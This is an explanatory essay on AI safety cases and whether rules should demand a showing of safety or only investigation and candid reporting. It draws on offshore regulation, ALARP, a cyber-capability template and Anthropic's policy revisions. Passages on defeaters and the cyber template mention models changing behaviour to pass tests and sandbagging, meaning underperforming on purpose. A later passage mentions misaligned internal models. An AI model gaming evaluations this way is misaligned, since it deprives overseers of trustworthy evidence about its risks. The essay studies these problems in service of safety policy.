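# Whether AI safety cases can require a finding of safety or only a rigorous investigation

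## What a safety case is and what a rule can ask of it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written them for decades. More recently, AI companies and governments have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, started a research programme on them in 2024.

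Anyone who writes a safety case into a law or a company policy has to decide what happens if the argument for safety fails. The rule could require the developer only to investigate thoroughly and report the results, or it could forbid the developer to use the system until the investigation finds the risk acceptable. A thorough investigation will usually settle whether a well-understood machine is safe, so the choice matters more for advanced AI, where it may not. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the AI Security Institute, that nobody could yet produce "full and correct safety cases" for frontier systems. Requiring a finding of safety might therefore keep the strongest models off the market for years, while requiring only an investigation might let a company release a model whose dangers it has just documented.

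The US Congress is considering versions of both requirements, a finding of safety and a rigorous investigation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would make models meet safety standards set by the government. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Politicians do not always distinguish between the two requirements. Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026),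 but a company could investigate its model thoroughly and find that it is dangerous.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A widely used definition of a safety case comes from British military procurement. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a contractor must supply an argument and a body of evidence that make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular application in a particular environment. The AI Security Institute adopted this definition for AI in *Safety cases at AISI*. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) prefer "safe enough" in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, and treat it as equivalent to posing no unacceptable risk. The ministry means much the same, since its stated aim is to make risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, not to eliminate it.

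The claim must be precise enough to dispute. In one sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the claim is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. This figure is an acceptance criterion, a stated limit or test for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Early AI cases may have to use a vaguer criterion or a proxy, such as a list of dangerous capabilities that the model must lack. The claim also needs a scope. The sketch covers a model available through an online interface to anyone with a free account, with an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer must write a new case once the model has improved by more than a stated margin. Publishing the model's weights for anyone to download would fall outside that scope and require a separate case.

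Evidence can be test results, reports from red teams (people whose job is to attack the system), expert judgement, mathematical models, or records of how the company makes decisions. It supports the claim only if an argument connects the two. In the "inability argument", the most common kind in AI so far, a company argues that causing a catastrophe would take certain capabilities and that the model has none of them, so it cannot cause a catastrophe even if it or its user tries. The evidence that it lacks one of these capabilities might be that it failed a test on designing pathogens. That failure supports the argument only if the testers drew out the best the model could do, the test resembles the real task, and nobody will later add tools that make up for what the model lacks. A fact or possibility that would undermine a step like this is called a defeater. One defeater particular to AI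 is that a model may change its behaviour to pass the test.

*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for project teams, ranks arguments by strength. Deductive arguments, whose conclusion is already implicit in the evidence, are the strongest. Inductive arguments, which extrapolate beyond the evidence, are next, followed by arguments that rely on expert testimony or an appeal to custom. An inability argument, which claims that an AI system cannot do serious harm, is inductive at best, because no set of tests covers everything that millions of users will try.

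Feakins and colleagues, writing as safety engineers, think AI researchers rely too heavily on tests at the point of release, when a developer looks for trouble, finds none, and calls the model safe. They point out that aircraft makers test too, but that an aircraft is fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development. This objection bears on how much investigation a rule should require, because developers who start investigating a month before release can find a hazard, but by then it is late to design it out.

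Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must be about an outcome. A statement that the developer ran the best available tests describes a process, and someone still has to argue from the results that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases Explained*, a primer on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the question behind testing, "did we find problems?", with the question behind a safety case, "can we prove the AI is safe?" "Prove" is too strong, since Buhl and colleagues observe that evidence rarely establishes such claims with certainty and that a defeater may always turn up. A duty to investigate, meaning an obligation to carry out and record a specified inquiry whatever it finds, therefore strictly requires only the materials for a safety case, not the case itself.

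### Who writes, who reviews, who decides

Developers normally write the safety case, because they know the system best. An internal team or an outside auditor reviews it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. In the process that Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute describe for AI companies, a red team reviews the case. Either the red team or the decision-maker can reject it and return it to the writer with objections.

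The UK Ministry of Defence draws finer distinctions between signatures. Someone who "agrees" a report accepts that it fairly represents the situation, as far as they know. Someone who "endorses" it asserts that it meets policy and good practice. Someone who "authorises" it allows it to be issued and accepts responsibility. A contractor may write the whole argument, but under the ministry's standard only an accountable person may judge the risk tolerable.

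When a newspaper reports that a company "signed off" on a model's safety, it could mean that an assessor estimated the size of the risk, or that someone with authority accepted the risk and allowed the release. Only the second is an approval. An outside expert who publishes an opinion on the same evidence has made a private assessment, which doesn't permit or forbid the release, however good it is.

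### What "requiring a conclusion" can mean

The mildest requirement is a duty to conclude, which means that someone must state a reasoned judgement of the level of risk, favourable or not. The developer may not just hand over test results and leave the reader to work out what they imply. Honest assessors can always meet this requirement, because they can conclude that the risk is too high, or that the evidence puts it between two figures and they cannot narrow it further.

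A stricter rule allows the activity only if the evidence supports the claim that its risk is within a set limit. This is a duty to show safety, but it does not require anyone to find the system safe, just as a mandatory driving test does not oblige examiners to pass anyone. A developer can always comply by not releasing the model, as a candidate who fails the test can comply by not driving.

It is also possible to require a favourable verdict whatever the evidence. Hardly any legislator would write that down, but a fixed launch date with a compulsory statement of safety attached can come to the same thing. A verdict made to order tells its reader nothing. Suppose that 80 of every 100 models are safe enough, and that careful reviewers pass nine in ten of the safe ones and one in ten of the rest. They pass 72 safe models and 2 unsafe ones, so a model that passes has a 97 per cent chance of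 being safe. If the reviewers must pass everything, a model that passes has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, which is what it had before anyone looked. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds of safety after a favourable verdict = odds before × (chance that a safe system gets the verdict ÷ chance that an unsafe one does)

If investigators are ordered to approve a system, they will approve it whether or not it is safe, so their approval doesn't change the odds that it is safe. The company has paid for an investigation and received only a document. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues use for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirmation.

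Such an order also goes beyond what any rule can enforce. A rule can make assessors run a test, write up the result, sign it, and pay a penalty if they lie, but it cannot make them think the risk is low, because honest people will think so only if the evidence persuades them. Assessors told to find a system safe on weak evidence can refuse or resign. If they sign anyway, the signature shows only that they obeyed, and a reader who takes it for a judgement about the system is worse informed than one with no report.

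In its guidance on the defence standard, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts "not safe enough" as a valid outcome and tells the writers of the report to set out the shortfall and state that conclusion clearly. Read alone, one clause of the standard seems to require a finding of safety, because it says the contractor "shall ensure" that the safety case makes a compelling argument for safety and makes no provision for a system that is not safe. But neighbouring clauses oblige contractors to use methods capable of detecting counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements, and to identify how they will deal with any shortfalls. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the standard's definition in a different wording, under which the argument is "intended to justify" that the system is acceptably safe. That wording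 is easier to reconcile with the guidance, since an argument can be intended to justify a claim and fail.

### Four demands, from weakest to strongest

Leaving aside verdicts made to order, a rule can make four demands on a developer, each stronger than the one before.

A rule can require an investigation and a record of it. A 2026 draft bill in the United States comes close to this. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the bill would require companies to disclose how they identify, evaluate and reduce catastrophic risks, rather than requiring government approval before deployment. Licensed auditors would check on the companies.

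A rule can require an investigation and a stated conclusion. Buhl and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers submit safety cases to a regulator that has no formal power to penalise them or restrict deployment. The regulator learns what the developer thinks and why. Anthropic also states conclusions in its Risk Reports, which it publishes periodically to describe its models' risks and its reasons for proceeding.

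A rule can let the developer proceed only if the developer's own case meets a limit. A company might bind itself this way through its safety policy, with one team writing the case, another reviewing it, and the leadership committing not to release the model unless the case succeeds.

A rule can instead let the developer proceed only if an outside authority agrees that the case meets the limit. Regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways must approve a safety case before they license an operator to build or run a facility.

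We can compare the demands by applying each to the same developer. As in the sketch above, the limit is a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer's analysis gives a range for the true risk, and the figures here are only illustrative. A range from one in a billion to one in a hundred million is entirely below the limit, while a range from one in a hundred thousand to one in ten thousand is entirely above it. A range from one in a billion to one in a hundred thousand includes the limit, so the developer's evidence is inconclusive, showing neither that the risk is within the limit nor that it exceeds it.

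| What the rule demands | Risk shown to be below the limit | Risk shown to be above the limit | Neither shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | May release | May release | May release |
| Investigate and state a conclusion | May release | May release, after reporting that the risk is above the limit | May release, after reporting that the evidence is inconclusive |
| Proceed only if the developer's own case meets the limit | May release | May not release | May not release |
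| Proceed only if an outside authority agrees that the case meets the limit | May release, once the authority agrees | May not release | May not release |

A duty to investigate and a duty to conclude permit exactly the same releases. The duty to conclude also puts the company's conclusion on record, where colleagues, courts or journalists may later hold it against the company. The table covers only permission, and a developer may still decide against a release that the law allows. The two demands for a showing of safety also permit the same releases as each other if the developer and the authority interpret the evidence the same way, but often they won't. A company with a launch planned may read a result as favourable when an official would call it inconclusive, and an official may reject a sound case.

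The middle column seems the most troubling, since under the weaker demands a company may release a model that it has itself found to be over the limit. A legislature could fix that without requiring anyone to show safety. It could keep the duty to reach a conclusion and let the government stop any model that evidence shows to be over the limit. The entries in the middle column would then be much the same for every demand, and only the right-hand column would still separate the weaker demands from the stronger ones.

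That column depends on the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the government has a power to stop dangerous models, it has to show danger, and the release goes ahead if it can't. If the developer has a duty to show safety, inconclusive evidence stops the release. Buhl and colleagues build this duty into the idea of a safety case, whose readers assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The burden of proof also determines what happens when officials are slow or short of staff. All three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare would let the government block a dangerous model. If the government has only that power, a developer can release a model while officials are still reviewing it. An approval requirement such as the MONITOR Act's makes the developer wait for their decision.

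How sure a developer has to be is separate from who bears the burden, but it affects how often the burden matters. Suppose a developer is 85 per cent confident that the risk is below the limit. The model falls in the left-hand column if the rule requires 80 per cent confidence, but in the right-hand column, on the same evidence, if the rule requires 95 per cent. A drafter could write a duty to show safety but set the required confidence so low that almost every model passed, which would make the duty hard to distinguish from a duty to investigate.

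Some rules leave doubtful cases to a person's judgement. If the evidence falls short, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the contractor to give reasons for operating the system anyway and ways to reduce the remaining risk. If the finding is "not safe enough", the Duty Holder, the official responsible for the system's operation, still decides whether to use it. If a risk remains unacceptable after every practicable measure, the ministry refers it to senior officers, who may agree in writing to bear it, for example because of overriding military necessity. This is weaker than a duty to show safety, though someone has to sign for the exception.

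"May not release" also applies only to the release that the developer proposed. A company that cannot show the limit is met for a model open to everybody might be able to show it for a few hundred vetted users whose activity it monitors. Buhl and colleagues think AI safety cases may have to be limited to specific applications in a similar way, though they add that better methods of assessing and reducing risk may make a broad scope possible. The defence guidance also allows caveats, which are limits on use that make up for missing information. Before relying on them, the responsible official should consider how users of the equipment will learn of the limits, who will enforce them, and whether several limits together might create a new hazard.

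## The case for requiring developers to show that a system is safe enough

### Piper Alpha and the offshore rule

People who want AI developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it mostly argue from older industries, where such rules tended to follow a disaster. Habli and colleagues trace safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to a 1957 fire at Windscale. The best-known reform followed a gas explosion on 6 July 1988 on Piper Alpha, an Occidental Petroleum oil platform in the North Sea. The resulting fires destroyed the platform and killed 167 men.

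The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Cullen had traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly, found faults, and successfully prosecuted Occidental over some of them. One prosecution followed an accident in which the company's system for authorising maintenance work had broken down, and investigators thought the same system might have failed again in 1988. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations.

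Cullen's remedy was to make operators demonstrate safety themselves. His first recommendation, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require a safety case for every installation. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Wakeham told MPs that, in Cullen's view, a regulator could not take direct responsibility for managing safety from day to day (Hansard, 1991). The operators' trade association welcomed the recommendations (Vielvoye, 1990).

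Parliament's new regulations took effect in 1993, and from the end of November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk" in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). It put the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. The risk figures came from a limited number of the safety cases themselves, which weakens the evidence. Of 21 companies surveyed for the evaluation, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve gave more credit to Cullen's report. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.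 The response to Piper Alpha is therefore a good precedent for putting the burden of proof on the operator, but it doesn't establish how many lives doing so saves.

### The proposals for AI

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives the plainest statement of this view for AI. It proposes that a regulator set a limit for each kind of risk and that developers be required to show they stay below it. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. Developers could draw on the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and on the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

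Nobody can yet make an adequate safety case for much more capable systems, and Buhl and colleagues conclude that developers should not deploy such systems until somebody can. In their view, governments need not wait for the science needed to make such a case before they require developers to show that a system is safe enough.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that a model is safe. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could, or that other AI systems whose assessments have earned trust judge it safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from the first argument towards the last as models improve. They examined sixteen specific arguments and gave none of them full marks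 on all three of practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

They also want outside experts to write a "risk case" against the system, so that the regulator hears both sides before deciding. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. That history does not show that adding a risk case would do harm. A regulator who hears only from the developer has to notice what the developer left out on its own, and outside experts with time and money would help find those omissions.

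Relying on tests at release, which Feakins and colleagues criticise, is a more serious problem for this view because AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in aviation and nuclear power. If the criticism is right, a rule that requires developers to show safety only at release copies the least important part of the older practice. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) identify another difficulty in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Traditional cases assume that engineers built the system to a specification and know how it fails, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. The two criticisms are compatible, because developers can keep a log of hazards throughout training, as an aircraft maker would, and still lack the failure statistics that an aircraft maker has.

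Habli and colleagues' "BIG argument" (for balanced, integrated and grounded) widens the safety case by connecting claims about a model to claims about the whole system around it, such as a hospital ward or a ship, and then to ethical claims about who gains and who is put at risk. A model that is safe in a laboratory may be dangerous on a ward where nurses are too busy to question its advice.

### Why doubt should count against release

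The argument for putting the burden of proof on developers starts from the fact that they know more about their systems than the government does. A developer has seen the training data and the failed experiments, and Buhl and colleagues point out that some of this knowledge is hard to pass on even when the law requires sharing. If the government had to prove that a system was dangerous, it would be arguing with less information than the company has, and the company could protect its launch by not running a test that might reveal a danger. Skipping that test would weaken the company's case if it had to show that its system was safe enough.

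Taken alone, this supports only a duty to disclose. The case for a stronger requirement is that the people who gain from a release are often not the people it endangers. A company earns revenue from a new model, while an attack that the model makes possible could kill people who have never used it. Habli and colleagues would not accept an arrangement in which some groups bear risk but get no benefit. The company also decides when to launch, so without a rule it can accept a risk on behalf of people it never asked.

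A law that makes the company pay for harm afterwards works only when money can repair the harm and the company can afford to pay. Money cannot repair a death, and no company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Some releases are also irreversible, because once a developer has published a model's weights, others can copy them and no one can take the model offline. A developer that waits can usually still release the model later.

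Put together, these points make a mistaken release much worse than a mistaken delay, and a little arithmetic shows what follows. Call the probability that the system is dangerous p, the harm from releasing a dangerous system H, and the loss from holding back a safe one D. Waiting is better on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, which is the same as:

p > D ÷ (D + H)

If releasing a dangerous system and holding back a safe one are equally bad, waiting is better only when the system is more likely dangerous than not. If releasing a dangerous system is 999 times as bad, waiting is better once the chance of danger passes one in a thousand. A person can therefore think a model is very probably safe and still want the developer to wait for better evidence. But if a model's worst failures are minor and easy to correct, a mistaken release would do little harm, and a modest doubt is no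 reason to hold the model back.

A record without accidents does not prove that a system is safe. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. Seals on the shuttle's boosters had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster, which reassured managers. Feynman thought they should have treated the erosion as a warning that they did not understand the equipment.

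### How safe is "safe enough"

Supporters of this requirement accept that some risk will remain. The offshore regulations require operators to reduce the risk of major accidents to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable", a standard British engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). An operator may stop adding safeguards only when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

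As an invented example, suppose a safeguard would prevent an average of 0.1 deaths over a platform's life, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the operator to spend up to £200,000 on it. Under ALARP, which deliberately favours safety, the operator might have to spend £600,000 or £1 million, because a cost can exceed the benefit without being grossly disproportionate to it.

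Regulators often combine ALARP with an upper and a lower limit on risk. An activity whose risk is above the upper limit is forbidden, whatever its benefits. If the risk is below the lower limit, the operator doesn't have to reduce it further. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until it meets ALARP. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the upper limit at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. For both groups, it treats a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

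Limits on the risk to one person suit a factory better than a general-purpose AI model. A model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people somewhere in a country of 70 million. Each resident's yearly risk of dying that way would be 1 in 70 million, far below HSE's lower limit, but few people would call the model safe. In such cases a regulator needs to limit the probability of the event itself. HSE has a limit of this kind for industrial accidents, and the AI proposals use the same form.

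| Source | What the limit covers | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | An industrial accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Clymer and colleagues, as an example | An AI catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths | 1 in 1,000 over the period of deployment |
| Wasil and colleagues, as an example | A major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons | 1 in 100,000, with no period stated |
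| Buhl and colleagues, as an example | An AI-caused event that kills 1,000 or more people | 1 in 10 million per year |

Clymer and colleagues add that the limit should fall as the harm grows, as it does in aviation. It is less clear what ALARP would require for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem, but it does not seem able to do so alone. No cost is disproportionate to removing an infinite harm, so the developer would have to adopt every possible safeguard, including never releasing the model. A regulator would still have to decide what probability of such an outcome to tolerate.

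### A worked example: showing that a model cannot do serious cyber harm

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm through cyberattacks. After tests in 2026, developers can no longer support that conclusion for the strongest models, but the template still shows how such a case works and where it can fail.

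The top claim in Goemans and colleagues' safety case is that the deployed model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide it into two claims that together cover every attack, one about conventional attacks and the other about attacks unlike any seen before.

A developer cannot test a model on attacks that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks it offers evidence that it will monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if a new threat appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters: harm could spread faster than the developer can react, and the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Feakins and colleagues add that the template places evidence directly under the claim about novel attacks without an argument to connect them. The missing argument matters because monitoring helps a developer notice a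 new kind of attack but does not show that the model cannot carry one out.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. The developer concentrates on the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

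This step can fail if the list is incomplete, which is possible because governments keep some methods of attack secret. It can also fail if the easiest scenario is the wrong one to test. A model might be useless to a beginner who cannot follow its output but save an expert weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template measures gains in skill and does not yet account for attacks becoming larger or more frequent. A criminal gang that learned nothing from a model could still use it to attack far more targets.

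The developer cannot test the model on a real power grid, so it uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. A low score is evidence of safety only if the exercises predict success in real attacks and the pass mark matches what an apprentice could do. To set the mark, the developer might have people of known skill attempt the exercises without the model. However, these volunteers may be less determined than real attackers, and evaluators who want the launch to go ahead may choose exercises on which the model does badly. Scoring each set separately could also hide what the model can do when it combines the skills.

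The developer can then run the model automatically, run it with some human guidance, or have people attempt the exercises with its help. If all the scores fall below the apprentice's mark, the developer still has to show that they reflect the model's full ability. Testers may have used poor prompts or given the model too few tools. Under the template, they should keep improving both, and train the model further on similar tasks, until the gains tail off. Even then, a hostile state might get more out of the model by using a private database of software flaws. A sufficiently advanced model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training can sometimes bring out an ability the model is hiding, but Goemans and colleagues list several reasons why it might not.

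A developer can allow for some of these weaknesses by setting the pass mark well below the dangerous level. Clymer and colleagues call the gap a margin of safety and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even the easier versions is probably far from being able to do the dangerous task itself.

The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions should attach probabilities. If a case rests on ten independent claims and a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60 per cent. If one failed, the top claim might still be true, but the argument would no longer establish it. Supporters can reply that this doubt exists whether or not anyone writes it down. A developer who publishes only the test scores relies on the same claims without stating them, so a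 reviewer has nothing to dispute.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that developers cannot meet a limit that nobody has agreed on. For a year-long deployment, the example limits from Clymer and colleagues and from Buhl and colleagues differ by a factor of ten thousand. Goemans and colleagues chose not to use a numerical limit because they thought nobody could yet reliably measure AI risk against one. Feakins and colleagues add that other industries have standards from which engineers derive detailed safety requirements, and frontier AI has none.

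Wasil and colleagues would let regulators set the limit, as they have for nuclear reactors without waiting for everyone to agree. A regulator could also avoid a number by requiring that risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), or by using a comparison, as makers of self-driving cars often do when they aim to be at least as safe as a human driver. However, Lee and colleagues note that many of the existing systems used as baselines were never certified. A legislature can answer the complaint that there is no limit by choosing one, but that helps less when a developer can't measure risk finely enough to show that its system meets the limit. A limit of 1 in 10 million is easy to choose, but gathering the evidence to meet it may be impossible. Under this rule that developer has to wait, which Buhl and colleagues accept for sufficiently advanced systems.

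Critics also say a strict rule stops careful developers but not careless ones. This is a strong objection to voluntary promises by companies. Anthropic, for example, first promised not to develop more dangerous models until its security was good enough, and has since rewritten its policy around published Risk Reports. A company that keeps such a promise while its rivals continue may lose its market without making anybody safer.

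Supporters reply that this is why the rule should be law. Cullen's regime covered every installation on the British continental shelf, so no operator could gain by skipping the safety case. Wasil and colleagues make the same point about the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, which companies are free to ignore. Buhl and colleagues think a legal requirement is affordable because only a few well-funded companies build frontier models.

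The comparison with oil is limited because AI companies can more easily avoid a country's rules. An operator that wants North Sea oil has to drill there under local rules, whereas an AI company can train a model in one country and serve customers in another. A government can forbid sales at home, but it can't easily stop a foreign developer from publishing weights that anyone can download. Even among developers that follow the process, an honest one who admits to a gap in the evidence may fail, while a less scrupulous one passes with a smoother document. The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006 even though it had a safety case. The law therefore helps careful developers only if reviewers can recognize an unsound case when it is well written.

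The remaining objection is that a rule about risk leaves out the good a model could do. A model that finds new drugs or repairs software flaws saves lives that would be lost if developers held it back. This makes D larger in the formula above, so it takes greater doubt to justify waiting. Buhl and colleagues list defensive uses of dangerous capabilities among the open questions for inability arguments. If attackers already have similar tools, people are at risk even without the new model.

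Goemans and colleagues reply that whoever sets the risk limit should weigh the benefits first, so that the safety case can deal with risk alone. This keeps a company from using a sales forecast to excuse a weak safety argument. But under a single limit for all models, one that brings a medical breakthrough is allowed no more risk than a slightly better chatbot, and a regulator who sets the limit years ahead has to guess at the benefits. Habli and colleagues instead put the weighing in the safety case, where the developer has to show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly shared among everyone affected. This suits a hospital system with identifiable patients better than a model with millions of users. It also lets the developer make the first estimate of its own product's benefits, so Habli and colleagues want the people affected, or representatives such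 as regulators, to have a say in whether the trade-off is acceptable.

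## The case for requiring investigation and candid reporting

Anthropic has applied both kinds of rule to itself. From 2023 it promised to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep to an acceptable level. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with one to investigate the risks of its models and publish its conclusions, favourable or not. The policy is voluntary and Anthropic can rewrite it, so it binds the company less than a law would. But Anthropic had worked under a duty to show safety for more than two years, and the people who wanted to replace that duty have explained in detail what they thought was wrong with it.

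### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic calls these rules its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, the company undertook "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. It set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to significantly help a science graduate who wants to make a biological weapon. Whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, Anthropic had to make "the required showing". This included a compelling case that it had considered the most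 likely and most serious kinds of misuse, and strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to demonstrate that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from the model, and forecast whether the results would change before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply stricter safeguards. If it could not show that those safeguards were good enough, it would restrict the model's release and the training of more capable models. As a last resort, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. Inconclusive evidence therefore counted against the model, so Anthropic had a duty to show safety. However, its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether it had met that duty.

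The promise included what Williams and Freund call an "escape clause", which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. It had also left the safeguards for its highest thresholds largely undefined, hoping to work them out before any model reached those thresholds.

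Anthropic removed the promise in Version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It attributed the change to tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone (Anthropic, 2026). It kept its existing safeguards and added the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. Four smaller revisions followed, none of which restored the promise. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

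| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot show that a model is below a danger threshold | Treats the model as above it and applies stricter safeguards | Reports the evidence and the remaining risk |
| Anthropic cannot show that its safeguards are adequate | Restricts release and further training | Explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risk |
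| A rival reaches the threshold with weaker safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, after acknowledging the danger | May proceed, but needs its board's approval if the comparison with rivals plays a major part |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research | Applies the same rules as to any other model | Delays until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |

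### What goes into a Risk Report

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models. It also covers any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by automating research or by being misaligned, which means pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A rule that applied only at release would miss these internal models, even though a misaligned model that helps train its successors could do damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

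In the first, factual part of a report, Anthropic describes how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, how each might come about, what its tests found, and how well its safeguards work. It then estimates how much of each risk remains after those safeguards and gives an overall assessment. It also considers whether earlier decisions still seem reasonable, including any decision since the last report to start using a risky model internally.

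Anthropic must then explain "whether, and if so why," it believes that the benefits justify the risks. The wording allows the answer to be no, but the policy does not specify what Anthropic would then have to do, and it contains no acceptance criterion. Anthropic also weighs the benefits of its own product in the same document in which it estimates the risks, which Goemans and colleagues wanted to avoid. It has accepted the duties to investigate and to conclude, but has given up the duty to show safety.

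Two of Anthropic's promises about candour go further than a typical safety case. One is to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", so its staff have to look for evidence that their own model is dangerous, as outsiders writing a risk case would. The other is to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that rivals already create.

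The second promise matters because a company can easily make its own risk look small by pointing to its competitors. Suppose four companies' models together create a 2 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and a fifth company's model would raise it to 2.1 per cent. The fifth company can truthfully report that it adds only a tenth of a percentage point. But if the models are similar, each of the other four can claim the same about its own, and the public still faces a risk of 2.1 per cent. Anthropic may use this kind of argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis, to justify going ahead. If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it must also describe how its rivals compare, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

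### Who approves a report and who checks it

Anthropic's own experts write the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide what it means for the company's plans. They pass their decision to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust need to approve a decision to go ahead only when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in it. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy of the report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

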